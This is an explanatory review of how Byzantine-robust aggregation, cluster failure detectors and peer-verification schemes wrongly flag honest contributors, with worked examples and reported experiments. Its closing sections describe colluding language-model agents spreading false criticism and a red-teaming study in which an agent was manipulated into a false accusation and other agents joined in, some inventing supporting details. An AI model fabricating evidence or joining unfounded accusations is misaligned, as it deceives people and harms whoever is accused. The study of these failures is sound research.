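At a perfect solution, that average gradient would be zero. The second term vanishes with enough training, but the first doesn't. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains why by treating a robust rule as a source of slightly wrong gradients, whose error includes the robustness coefficient times G². That error limits how close training can reliably get to the optimum.

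Chen and colleagues show that a better choice of settings can't always avoid the loss, which the formula alone doesn't establish because it is an upper bound. For any rule that withstands f̂ Byzantine contributors, they construct a training problem where the squared gradient never settles below f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), whatever the constant step size. In the example, this minimum is 2 × 4/8 = 1, which equals the squared gradient at w = 1. Their construction resembles the example, with two groups of contributors that prefer different values. Its Byzantine contributors follow the training procedure, so the loss comes from the filter alone.

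By contrast, training can diverge if f̂ is too small. Chen and colleagues construct cases where the error grows without limit from any starting point.

### What happens in training experiments

These bounds describe the worst case, so we also need to measure how much filtering reduces accuracy on ordinary data. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. They divided 50,000 pictures equally among 16 contributors and combined the contributors' updates with a trimmed mean. They varied the heterogeneity of the data, from a similar mix of classes for every contributor to a few classes making up most of each contributor's pictures. Any Byzantine contributors sent random noise.

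The table shows the percentage of pictures that the trained model classified correctly. Guessing would get 10%.

| f̂ | No Byzantine contributors, very different data | No Byzantine contributors, similar data | Four Byzantine contributors, very different data | Four Byzantine contributors, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
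| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When nobody cheated, increasing protection by raising f̂ from 0 to 7 caused a loss of 22 percentage points with very different data, but only about 2 with similar data.

The results also show that setting f̂ too low reduces accuracy far more than setting it too high. With four Byzantine contributors and very different data, setting f̂ one too low reduced accuracy from 54.6% to 11.5%, barely better than guessing, while setting it one too high reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. When the data were similar, setting it one too low reduced accuracy by 50 points, and setting it one too high had almost no effect.

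The bound is a poor guide to the size of the loss, though. For 16 honest contributors, it rises more than fivefold between f̂ = 2 and f̂ = 7, from 0.14 to 0.78, while the accuracy loss in the most heterogeneous version less than doubled, from 12.6 points to 22.2. Many operators would consider f̂ = 2 a modest setting, and even f̂ = 1 lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

At f̂ = 4 with very different data, the table surprisingly shows the model doing better with four Byzantine contributors (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). This is probably because the trimmed mean deletes eight of the 16 values whether or not anyone cheats. When four contributors send wild noise, their values are among the extremes, so only about four of the deleted values are honest, compared with all eight when nobody cheats. With no cheaters, the honest contributors had more data between them, but the filter discarded more of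 what they sent. With similar data the order reverses, presumably because deleting honest values does less harm and having more data matters more.

Yang and colleagues ran similar experiments on CIFAR-10, also with only honest contributors, and found larger losses. When contributors' data differed greatly, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy from about 89% to about 40%. The trimmed mean's accuracy fell from about 89% to 10%, so a model that worked well under plain averaging became no better than guessing. The theory doesn't explain why the losses were so much larger than in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that Yang and colleagues' server filtered and combined gradients after every step, whereas Chen and colleagues' contributors took 49 steps on their own data between rounds in the most heterogeneous version.

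Researchers had seen such failures before they had a theory to explain them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) reports that existing robust rules failed to converge when contributors had different data, even with no Byzantine contributors.

Some newer rules may be less sensitive to the choice of f̂. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) compares setting f̂ to the true number with setting it to the largest possible number. Under some attacks the trimmed mean and Krum gave poor results, but the new rule was about equally accurate with either setting, which is useful to an operator who can't estimate f. This result doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns the worst possible contributions rather than those in a particular experiment.

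### When filtering costs little

A high false-alarm rate can still cause only a small loss. If five honest machines send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 deletes 1 and 5. That removes 40% of the honest values, but the average is still 3 because the deleted values balance each other. The loss is large when the honest values are lopsided, as when most machines agree and a few differ from them in the same direction.

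The loss disappears when the honest contributions are identical. G² is then zero, and so is the error that training can't remove. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) explains that identical honest contributions are trivial to recognise as long as they form a majority, so the rule recovers their average exactly.

Even when all machines draw on the same data, they rarely compute identical gradients, because each usually works from a small random sample. Averaging removes much of this noise, and a rule that keeps only a few gradients loses some of that benefit. Krum keeps only one, so it may need up to n times as many steps as plain averaging when no machine is Byzantine, according to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019). This slowdown can occur even when there are no lasting differences between the machines.

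An operator can also accept weaker protection. In the ten-contributor example, a server could delete only values more than 10 away from the median. It would keep both 6s and output the correct mean of 2. But a Byzantine contributor could then send 10 and shift the result, even if everyone else agreed on 1. This rule is not (f, κ)-robust for any finite κ, so the bound does not apply to it. The damage would still be limited, because the server would delete an extreme value such as a million. A group whose honest members often differ may find this tradeoff acceptable.

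A more practical compromise is to change the rule during training. *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025), a summary from NJU MCG, the Nanjing University research group where Yang and colleagues work, recommends robust aggregation for most of the training, so that a faulty machine doesn't force a restart. Near the end, if the machines are healthy, the server switches to the plain mean. The convergence formula suggests why this could work. Early on, the term that shrinks as T grows is large, and the filter's lasting error is a small part of the total. The filter becomes the main obstacle to a better model only later.

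Someone has to judge that the machines are healthy, meaning that f is now zero, before the switch is made. The owner of a data centre can check this by inspecting its own hardware, but in an open federation, an attacker that knew about the switch could send honest gradients until the filter was off.

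## Which honest systems are cut off most often?

Most filters judge a contribution by its distance from the others, so honest contributors with unusual data are at greatest risk of being cut off. Distance is good evidence of misbehaviour when honest contributions lie close together, because honest machines then seldom send anything far from the rest. The evidence weakens as honest data diverge. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that a hospital's images reflect the patients of its region, so honest gradients can point in different directions. If a hospital's honest gradients are as far from the majority as a faulty machine's would be, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and a flag hardly changes the odds that the hospital is misbehaving.

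### A hospital with rare patients

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a diagnostic model together. Two treat patients with a rare disease that the other eight have never seen. One parameter, w, controls how the model recognises this disease, and its starting value is 0. The two hospitals' data fit w = 5 best, so each sends a gradient of w − 5. The other eight send 0.

In the first round the server receives two values of −5 and eight of 0. The plain mean is −1, and because training moves a parameter against its gradient, w rises. It keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps until it reaches 5. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 deletes both −5s and two of the 0s, and outputs 0. The same happens in every round, so the model never learns the disease, although nobody cheated. Patients with the disease get worse predictions at the two hospitals that offered the data, and at any of the other eight that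 later see such a patient.

Some monitors use a model's loss (its average error on a contributor's data) instead of distance. Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024), in *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, score each contributor by (1 + its loss)/(1 + the lowest loss of any contributor). The server drops anyone above a threshold from later rounds, and the threshold can be the mean or median score. If the eight ordinary hospitals have a loss of 0.2 and the two with rare patients have 0.8, the scores are 1 and 1.5. The mean is 1.1, so the server excludes the two hospitals with rare patients. The model then gets no training on their data, its loss there stays high, and a second check would seem to confirm the first. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) describes such a feedback loop, in which undervaluing or excluding contributors with rare data further marginalises already underrepresented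 groups.

Unusual contributors may also leave because of their own false alarms. In *Poison to Detect* (2025), contributors monitor the server for signs that it is making the model overfit to one of them. A contributor with unique data may see the shared model closely follow its update because no other contributor's data offset it. It may then suspect an honest server and, if its threshold is strict, withdraw from training.

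### How many honest contributors get rejected

The clearest counts come from tests without attackers, where every flag is a false alarm. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detection methods this way. The CIFAR-10 test had 100 contributors and sent half of each class's pictures to one tenth of them. The test on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset that is naturally uneven because people write differently, had 300 contributors. The table shows the share of honest contributors that five of the methods flagged in an average round.

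| Method | How it judges | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Clusters the contributions and flags outliers | 43% | 39% |
| FLDetector | Compares each contribution with a prediction from past ones | 35% | 37% |
| FLTrust | Compares each contribution with one from the server's own data | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSight | Also looks for malicious contributors | 0% | 7% |
| SafeFL-CL | Compares losses on synthetic data | 0% | 0% |

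SafeFL-CL is Dou and colleagues' own method, and some of their figures are hard to reconcile. A sister version is designed to flag about half the contributors in every round, yet they report that it judged 94% correctly on CIFAR-10 when all were honest. In their tests with 30% of contributors attacking, the error rates match the overall accuracy only if the false-positive and false-negative columns are swapped. Whether or not the columns are swapped, FLAME and FLDetector flagged a smaller share of honest contributors under five different attacks on CIFAR-10 than with no attack. The attackers probably stood out so clearly that honest contributors looked normal beside them.

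Greater differences between contributors' data can more than double the false-alarm rate. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) divided MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, among 50 contributors, ten of whom trained on wrong labels. Ten of the 50 took part in each of 100 rounds. The server rejected an update if it was much less useful than the others on 1,000 test images, or if its direction and size were too unlike theirs. When the contributors' data differed moderately, the server rejected 9.7% of honest updates and 95.8% of malicious ones. When the data differed severely, it rejected 23.1% of honest updates and only 88.6% of malicious ones.

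Four fifths of the contributors were honest, so about 51% of the rejected updates in the severe case came from honest contributors, compared with 29% in the moderate case. The false-alarm rate in the moderate case was 10.1% without the attackers, almost the same as with them.

*TinyGuard* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Its detector also monitored 50 contributors training on MNIST, a fifth of them Byzantine, and about 80% of its flags were correct whether the data were moderately or extremely uneven. If it caught all ten attackers, it would have flagged around 6% of the honest contributors. But the attackers reversed the signs of their gradients, a crude attack that is easy to tell from an unusual dataset. Uneven data does the most harm when misbehaviour is subtle enough to look like honest variation.

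None of these experiments shows which honest contributors the detectors flagged. Shrestha and Joshi say their averages don't show whether contributors with very skewed or small datasets are rejected more often. Evidence that they are comes mainly from how the rules work and from the accuracy of the finished models.

### Which users get worse predictions

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* reports a test with no Byzantine contributors. The test used a version of MNIST in which each digit had only a fraction as many examples as the one before, divided unevenly among 20 contributors. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. The three lower scores correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest, so those models would have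 been useless to someone who needed to read a rare digit.

*FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divided a collection of skin-disease pictures among 20 contributors and added visual noise to the pictures of four of them to simulate rare data. Another tenth of the contributors had wrong labels on all their pictures. The model has a high loss on both groups, because it has seen too few noisy pictures to classify them well and because wrong labels make its correct answers count as errors. A monitor that uses only the loss can't tell the contributors with rare data from those with wrong labels.

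Wu and colleagues tested each model on clean and noisy pictures and took the lower of the two accuracies as its worst-case accuracy. They combined a robust method with each of four training methods that give extra weight to contributors the model serves badly. On the skin pictures, all four combinations had lower worst-case accuracy than the original training method alone. The largest drop was from 48.0% to 22.7%, while the average over clean and noisy pictures fell only from 53.3% to 45.2%. One further robust method did much better, at 47.4%, but Wu and colleagues had given it the exact number of contributors with wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, however, one of the four combinations raised worst-case accuracy from 69.1% to 76.5%. Added noise is also only a rough substitute for a real minority of patients.

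### When no rule can separate the two

The same bucketing paper argues that a server cannot tell a "weird" honest contributor from a malicious one, and proves that some error is therefore unavoidable. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) found how many Byzantine contributors a group can withstand before the error becomes unbounded.

Earlier theory assumed that the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds some fixed G². That assumption fails even for fitting a straight line to data, where the variance can grow without limit as the model moves away from the solution. Allouah and colleagues therefore assume only that, at every setting of the model,

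variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² × (size of their average)²

B measures how fast disagreement grows when the honest contributors, taken together, still want to change the model a lot. Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error once the Byzantine share f/n reaches

1/(2 + B²)

The limit on the Byzantine share is the familiar one half when B is 0, a third when B² is 1, a fifth when B² is 3 and a tenth when B² is 8. Below the limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), which grows rapidly as the share approaches the limit.

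The ten hospitals show why an honest majority may not be enough. Suppose two of the eight hospitals without rare patients are Byzantine and pretend to have some, sending w − 100 as if their data best fitted w = 100. The server now receives six 0s, two gradients that favour 5 and two that favour 100. Eight of the ten hospitals are honest, but only four claim to have data on the disease, and they are split evenly. The gradients don't show which pair has real patients. Whatever value the server chooses is at least 47.5 away from at least one of 5 and 100, and the Byzantine pair could increase that distance without limit by claiming a larger number. In this example G is 0 and B² is 3, so the limit is 1/5, which equals the Byzantine share.

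Loosening a filter's threshold would keep some honest hospitals from being cut off, but it would also let more attacks through, because attackers can keep their contributions within the honest spread. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* found that well-known attacks designed for identical data became significantly more effective when adjusted to the differences among honest contributors.

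The limit applies to the worst problem that satisfies the assumption, so a group with more information can sometimes do better. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) shows that adaptive clipping can beat the 2023 error bound if the honest gradients are not too large when training starts. Most proposed repairs also depend on an extra assumption.

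### Averaging before filtering

Bucketing makes honest contributions more alike before filtering. The server shuffles the contributions, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust aggregator to the averages. The averaging divides the variance among honest contributions by about s. The table shows the effect of pairs (s = 2) on the lopsided MNIST data, with 20 honest contributors.

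| Rule | Accuracy without bucketing | Accuracy with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% |

Bucketing relies on Byzantine contributors being few, because one can spoil a whole group's average. When contributions are averaged in pairs, a Byzantine share of 20% can corrupt 40% of the averages. In theory, the two medians can still handle this because they only require a corrupted share below one half, but Krum cannot because it requires less than a quarter.

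Pairing also wouldn't help the hospitals with rare patients. Ten hospitals make five pairs, at most two of which contain a hospital that knows the disease, so the median of the five averages is still 0. With two groups of five, the server would get the correct −1, because the median of two values is their mean, but a single Byzantine hospital could then corrupt half the averages. Allouah and colleagues add in *Fixing by Mixing* that random grouping can't guarantee less heterogeneity in every round, because similar contributors sometimes land in the same group.

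They proposed nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which replaces each contribution with the average of the n − f̂ contributions closest to it, including itself. A robust aggregator is then applied to the averages. Suppose all ten hospitals are honest and the server is configured for at most one Byzantine contributor (f̂ = 1). Each ordinary hospital's nine nearest contributions are the eight 0s and one −5, which average −0.56. The coordinate-wise median is therefore −0.56 with mixing, compared with 0 without it. Training then moves w towards 5, a little more slowly than with the plain mean.

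If the server sets f̂ to 2, the eight ordinary hospitals mix only with one another and the median returns to 0. So mixing preserves a minority's influence only if the minority is larger than f̂. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, mixing consistently estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing did.

### Clipping large updates

Clipping shortens a large contribution instead of removing it. In centred clipping, the server starts with a guess at the honest average, pulls any contribution further than τ from the guess back to that distance, and then takes the plain mean. If the guess is 0 and τ is 2, the two −5s become −2s and the mean is −0.4. The update is smaller than it should be, but it still moves w in the right direction, and w eventually reaches 5. A Byzantine hospital that sent a million could change the mean by at most 0.2 in that round.

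On the lopsided MNIST data, centred clipping reached 98.8% accuracy without bucketing, the same as plain averaging. The theoretical guarantee covers a Byzantine share of up to 10%. It also requires a clipping radius suited to how much honest contributors differ, which the server usually doesn't know.

Allouah and colleagues found in 2025 that how well a fixed clipping threshold worked depended heavily on how much the contributors' data differed and how many attackers there were. They trained on MNIST with 15 contributors and nearest-neighbour mixing. When the data differed greatly, clipping gradients to a length of 2 was the best fixed setting they tested, but a length of 20 did much better when the differences were extreme. Even with a length of 2 and greatly differing data, accuracy under the worst attack fell below 50% when the number of attackers rose from three to four.

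Their adaptive method avoids choosing a length in advance. The server shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down. With 15 contributors and f = 3, it shortens four. This matched or beat the best fixed length in every configuration they tried, and helped most when contributors' data were very different and there were many attackers. The server has to know f, or a limit on it, and it shortens k gradients even when nobody cheats.

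Adaptive clipping would not preserve the influence of the rare-disease data. With ten hospitals and f = 2, the server would shorten the three longest gradients to the length of the fourth longest, which is 0 in the one-parameter example. Adaptive clipping keeps the formal robustness guarantee, which forces the output to equal the value shared by eight of the ten hospitals. Fixed clipping can preserve the minority's influence because it gives up that guarantee.

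### Trust scores from trial data

A server with some data of its own can check whether a contribution is useful, however unusual it looks. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) have the server apply each contributor's gradient to the current model separately and measure how much the loss falls on a small trial dataset. The more a gradient lowers the loss, the more weight its contributor gets. The server ignores any gradient that raises the trial loss in that round, but combines each new weight with earlier ones, so one bad round doesn't erase a contributor's record. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on heart recordings from medical institutions. It can work even when most contributors are Byzantine, as long as one, such as the server itself, is reliably honest.

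This replaces the assumption of an honest majority with the assumption that the trial data resemble everyone's data. If the server's trial set contains no patients with the rare disease, the two hospitals' updates won't lower the loss on it, and they get no weight for what they know. A handful of such patients in the trial set could reverse that. Molodtsov and colleagues' theory also requires honest contributors to be fairly similar. One of their convergence theorems requires the equivalent of B² to be at most 1/12, whereas B² is 3 in the hospital example. FLTrust, which also relies on data held by the server, still flagged 18% of honest contributors on CIFAR-10 in Dou and colleagues' test.

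Wu and colleagues' fix uses a second score alongside the loss, which measures how clearly the model's internal representation separates a contributor's pictures into groups and requires no labels. When pictures are rare and difficult, the model has a high loss and also separates them poorly. If the loss is high but the separation is good, the labels are probably wrong. The server drops contributors with suspicious labels and gives extra weight to those with difficult data. Compared with plain averaging, this raised worst-case accuracy from 37.8% to 54.4% on the skin pictures and from 74.4% to 80.2% on brain scans. However, each contributor calculates its own two scores, so the method works better for hospitals that make labelling mistakes than against attackers, who can report false scores.

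Trust scores also allow a lighter sanction than rejection. Shrestha and Joshi compared their screening with a version that only reduced the weight of distrusted contributors. When contributors' data differed severely, weighting alone reached 96.4% accuracy and screening 95.3%, although weighting let in every malicious update at reduced influence. When the data differed moderately, the two were nearly equal. They still see a use for rejection when accepted contributors earn credit or payment, since an attacker with a small weight would still collect it.

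A server can also look for evidence outside the updates. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes remote attestation, in which a contributor's machine proves to the server that it is running the agreed software. A hospital with rare patients can pass that check as easily as any other, but so can a hospital with wrong labels, unless the server can also verify the data.

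## How does one wrong accusation spread?

When members of a group judge one another and share their verdicts, one monitor's mistake can turn the whole group against an honest member. The mistake usually goes no further if a central server wrongly drops a machine's gradient. How far a false accusation spreads among members depends on whether the others check it themselves and whether the accused can answer it in time. The clearest measurements come from clusters of computers, where the only possible accusation is that a machine has stopped working.

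### How computers in a cluster check one another

*SWIM*, by Das, Gupta and Motivala, describes a protocol that gives every machine in a cluster a current list of the working machines, without a central server. In each round, which lasts a second or two, every machine picks another one and sends it a short message called a ping. If machine A pings machine B and gets no reply, B may have crashed, or the connection between them may be congested. A therefore asks one or more other machines to ping B and forward any reply. The check fails only if A has heard nothing from B by either route when the round ends.

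A then spreads the news by gossip, attaching it to the pings and replies that A sends anyway. Each machine that receives the news passes it on in the same way, so the time it takes to reach everyone grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

In the simplest version of SWIM, every machine that hears that B has failed deletes B from its list, so a single failed check expels B from the whole group. Suppose the network loses 10% of messages and A asks only one other machine for help. The direct route needs a ping and a reply, so it fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). The indirect route needs four messages and fails 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If the losses are independent, the false-alarm rate of one check is 0.19 × 0.34, or about 6.5%. In a group of 17 machines, that means about one false alarm per round.

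To reduce these errors, Das and colleagues added a "suspected" state. After a failed check, A gossips only that it suspects B. B stays on every machine's list, and the other machines keep pinging it. If B receives a message that it is suspected, it gossips that it is alive. If a machine still suspects B when a timer runs out, it declares B faulty and gossips this to the others, overriding all earlier messages about B. Messages about B also carry a version number that only B can raise, so machines can tell B's latest denial from an old message.

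Das and colleagues tested three versions of the protocol with 10% message loss, while 17 machines tried to join a group one after another. With the suspected state, which gives an accused machine a chance to answer, the group settled at 12 of the 17 machines. Without it, the group settled at four when machines spread news of failures by gossip, and at two when they announced each failure in a single broadcast.

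### When the monitor is the faulty machine

A denial helps only if the accuser reads it. *Lifeguard* (Dadgar, Phillips and Currey, 2017) traced many false alarms to monitors that were too busy to read denials. Its authors develop Consul, a tool built on SWIM that some customers run in groups of more than 6,000 machines. The false alarms typically began when a few machines ran short of processing power, for example during a burst of web traffic or while converting video.

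Suppose machine A is overloaded and pings machine B, which is healthy. B replies at once, but A doesn't read the reply in time, or the ones that other machines forward. A announces that it suspects B. B sends a denial, but A doesn't read that either, and declares B faulty when A's timer runs out. Healthy machines receive the declaration through gossip and drop B too. In Consul, B can return by raising its version number, but if A stays slow, B may switch repeatedly between "failed" and "healthy". Each switch can trigger resource-intensive work, such as moving data to other machines.

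Dadgar and colleagues reproduced the problem with 100 virtual machines, overloading some of them for five minutes. One overloaded machine caused some false alarms. When four were overloaded, healthy machines made hundreds of false failure reports about other healthy machines, even though 96% of the monitors were working properly and none was designed to send false reports.

### Making an impaired monitor slower to accuse

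Dadgar and colleagues' remedy, also called Lifeguard, makes each machine consider that it may be the faulty one. Every machine keeps a score between 0 and 8. The score rises by one when a probe fails, when the machine has to deny a suspicion about itself, or when a machine it asked for help doesn't report back. It falls by one when a probe succeeds. Helpers now report even if B hasn't answered them, so A can tell whether only B is silent or the helpers are silent too, which probably means A itself is in trouble.

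A machine multiplies its usual waiting times by its score plus one. A healthy machine waits half a second for a reply and starts a new probe every second. A machine with a score of 8 waits 4.5 seconds and starts a new probe every nine seconds.

Lifeguard also requires any machine that pings a suspected machine to include the suspicion in the ping, so the suspected machine can start denying it sooner.

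The last change is to the time a machine waits before it turns a suspicion into a verdict. The wait starts long and shrinks as other machines report suspicions of their own:

waiting time = max(Min, Max − (Max − Min) × log(C + 1)/log(K + 1))

C is the number of other machines that have independently reported suspecting B since the first report. K is the number of these additional reports needed to reduce the wait to its minimum, normally 3. In the main experiments, Min was 5 × log₁₀(n) seconds for a group of n machines, and Max was six times Min. For 100 machines, Min would be 10 seconds and Max 60 seconds.

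| Independent confirmations (C) | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 seconds |
| 1 | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 20.4 seconds |
| 3 | 10 seconds |

The first confirmation shortens A's wait the most, by 25 seconds, and the third shortens it by only about 10. Besides being evidence about B, a confirmation from another machine suggests that A is reading its messages and would probably have read a denial from B. An overloaded machine receives few confirmations in time, so it keeps waiting and may recover before it expels anyone.

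Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 copies of Consul and repeatedly froze the communications of up to 32 of them for about 0.1 to 33 seconds at a time. The table shows the total number of false failure reports, across all runs, about copies they had not frozen.

| Version | All false alarms | False alarms raised by healthy members |
|---|---|---|
| SWIM with the suspected state | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| SWIM plus the health score | 229,574 | 436 |
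| SWIM plus early notice | 318,935 | 591 |
| SWIM plus the shrinking wait | 10,174 | 89 |
| All three changes (Lifeguard) | 5,193 | 25 |

Together the changes removed more than 98% of the false alarms. The largest gain came from making accusers wait longer unless others confirmed the suspicion. Frozen members had raised 99.6% of SWIM's false alarms, and a frozen accuser can't read a denial however early it arrives. Early notice alone therefore reduced the total by just 6%, though it more than halved the false alarms from healthy members.

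Lifeguard's drawbacks were small. The median detection time for real failures stayed at about 12.4 seconds, but the slowest one in a thousand took 21.2 seconds instead of 19.4, and Lifeguard sent 11% more messages. Shorter waits make the tradeoff worse. At the fastest setting tested in *Lifeguard*, the median detection time fell by almost half and healthy members raised 69% fewer false alarms than under SWIM, but the total number of false alarms fell by less than 2%.

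These results don't carry over directly to policing dishonesty, because SWIM and Lifeguard detect only crashes. A machine that sends corrupted gradients passes every probe as long as it answers its pings. The protocol also treats every report as sincere, so one lying machine could declare any other machine faulty. And while a machine accused of crashing can refute the charge just by sending a message, someone has to check its work if it is accused of sending a false gradient.

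### Accusations among peers training a model

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents such a check for peers that train a model together without a trusted server. All peers have the same public training data, and a public random number determines which examples each peer uses in each step, so any peer can recompute any other peer's gradient. Before exchanging gradients, each peer publishes a hash of its own, a short fingerprint that changes if any digit of the gradient changes. The peers then combine the gradients using centred clipping.

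After each step, the peers jointly generate random numbers to choose a few validators and the peer each one will check, so an attacker can't predict when it will be checked. A validator recomputes its target's gradient and compares the result with the published hash. If they don't match, the validator accuses the target, and all the other peers recompute the gradient too. If the accusation is true, they ban the target and any peer that covered up for it; otherwise, they ban the accuser.

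Under this rule, an accusation reaches everyone, but nobody has to trust the accuser. A malicious peer is removed after one false accusation, so it can't keep falsely accusing others or stall the training by making everyone recompute gradients.

Like Ye and Steinhardt's Backfire, however, the rule also punishes honest mistakes, such as a report based on a miscalculation by the validator's own processor. A validator that approves everything without checking risks nothing, as Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss malicious validators. So an honest owner who doubts their hardware and wants to stay in the group does best to keep quiet. The protocol assumes that honest peers will follow its rules anyway, but the detection rate would fall if many of them kept quiet.

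A second rule covers violations that only one peer can see, such as a neighbour failing to send it data in time. The peer may remove the neighbour without proof, but it must leave as well, so an honest peer loses its place even when it is right. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that attackers can't gain from this rule, because each use removes at least one Byzantine peer and at most one honest one. If seven of 16 peers are Byzantine, removing one of each kind leaves six of 14, and the Byzantine share falls from 44% to 43%.

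That argument leaves out mistaken accusations between honest peers. Suppose a slow connection leads one honest peer to remove another, and the group loses both. Seven of the remaining 14 peers are then Byzantine, so the group no longer has the honest majority that the protocol's guarantees require.

In one of Gorbunov and colleagues' experiments, 16 peers trained an image classifier and seven of them attacked. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the attack starting. When nobody attacked, the final accuracy was at most 0.6% below that of plain averaging. But the Byzantine validators in these experiments never accused anyone, so the experiments did not test how well the group handles slander.

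### When honest machines get different answers

Checking by hash works only if honest machines get exactly the same result. Graphics processors, which do most AI training, add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the last digits. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. The difference is trivial for training, but the two results have different hashes. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) concludes that exact recomputation therefore can't verify work on these processors.

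Under Gorbunov and colleagues' rules, a rounding difference could make an honest validator accuse an honest peer. Every other peer would then recompute the gradient on its own hardware. Those whose result matched the accused peer's hash would ban the accuser, and the rest would ban the accused, so the group would no longer agree on who its members were.

One solution is to force every machine to add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (2025) does this with specially written operations, which add 60% overhead to training a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The alternative is to accept results within a set threshold, but some honest work will fall outside it.

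*OVIG* (2026) considers this risk for a company that trains a model for a client. The company puts down a deposit and loses some or all of it if a committee rejects its work. Let R be the payment for accepted work, L the penalty for rejected work and s the money the company could save by cheating. Since cheating succeeds with probability 1 − p and honest work with probability 1 − α, honesty pays better than cheating if

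(p − α)(R + L) > s

If the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate α, a large enough payment R and penalty L can make honesty the better choice, as *OVIG* also concludes. But false alarms cost an honest company α(R + L) on average, so a penalty that deters more cheats may also drive honest companies away.

A group can also respond to a flag without expelling anyone. *SENTINEL* (2026) studies training in which each machine holds a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next. When the check flags a result, the system temporarily substitutes a running average of earlier results. False alarms had no visible effect on the training curves. It would be harder to find a substitute for something like the data on rare patients.

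### Gossip among language-model agents

Most of what language-model agents do has no single correct result that others can recompute, so an agent that hears an accusation may have only the accuser's message and its own experience to go on. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents can sustain cooperation with this kind of evidence. Their system, ALIGN, lets agents post public messages about one another's conduct.

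One of their tests is a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up an amount c so that another agent gains a larger amount b. No two agents meet more than once, so the recipient can never repay the donor. But the recipient posts a message about what the donor did, in one of five tones that show how strongly it approves or disapproves. Later partners can read the message before deciding whether the donor deserves their help.

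Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if the game continues indefinitely and each agent values a point in the next round at c/b of a point now or more, where c is what the donor loses by helping and b is what the recipient gains. If the donor loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, the minimum is 0.2. At or above that value, an agent can gain by helping today to keep a good name, provided that recipients report truthfully and donors act on the reports. But it is equally stable for everyone to refuse help and ignore the gossip, so the proof doesn't show which outcome real agents will reach.

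In experiments with eight language models, six never donated without gossip, and the other two donated in 36% and 8% of rounds. With gossip, donation rates ranged from 60% to 100% across models. Agents occasionally criticised donors who had cooperated or praised ones who had not, but these errors didn't destroy cooperation overall.

Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues say capable agents compared the public messages with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and stopped helping the colluders.

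This check is limited when agents never meet twice. An agent can recognize a colluder's lie about itself, but it has no past dealings with a stranger against which to check an accusation. The reported measure, the gap between the two groups' average earnings, also doesn't show how much help individual honest agents lost because someone believed the false criticism. The gap could stay positive even if a few lost a lot.

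The content of the messages mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed what the digits meant, and several models did worse even then. A written message can include a reason, which helps readers judge whether the conduct deserved criticism. But Zhu and colleagues warn that without safeguards, people could exploit such a system to ostracise someone unfairly.

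### How a false claim attracts false evidence

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes such a case. Researchers tested an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted on forums, sent messages and traded. Agents could vote on one another's posts and comments, and a low reputation score restricted an agent's access to some tools.

The researchers manipulated one agent into publicly and falsely claiming that another was behaving suspiciously. They then prompted a few others to support the claim. More agents joined in, and the post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The original accuser wrote 108 of the comments. Some agents invented supporting details, for example that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent objected that the discussion was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes.

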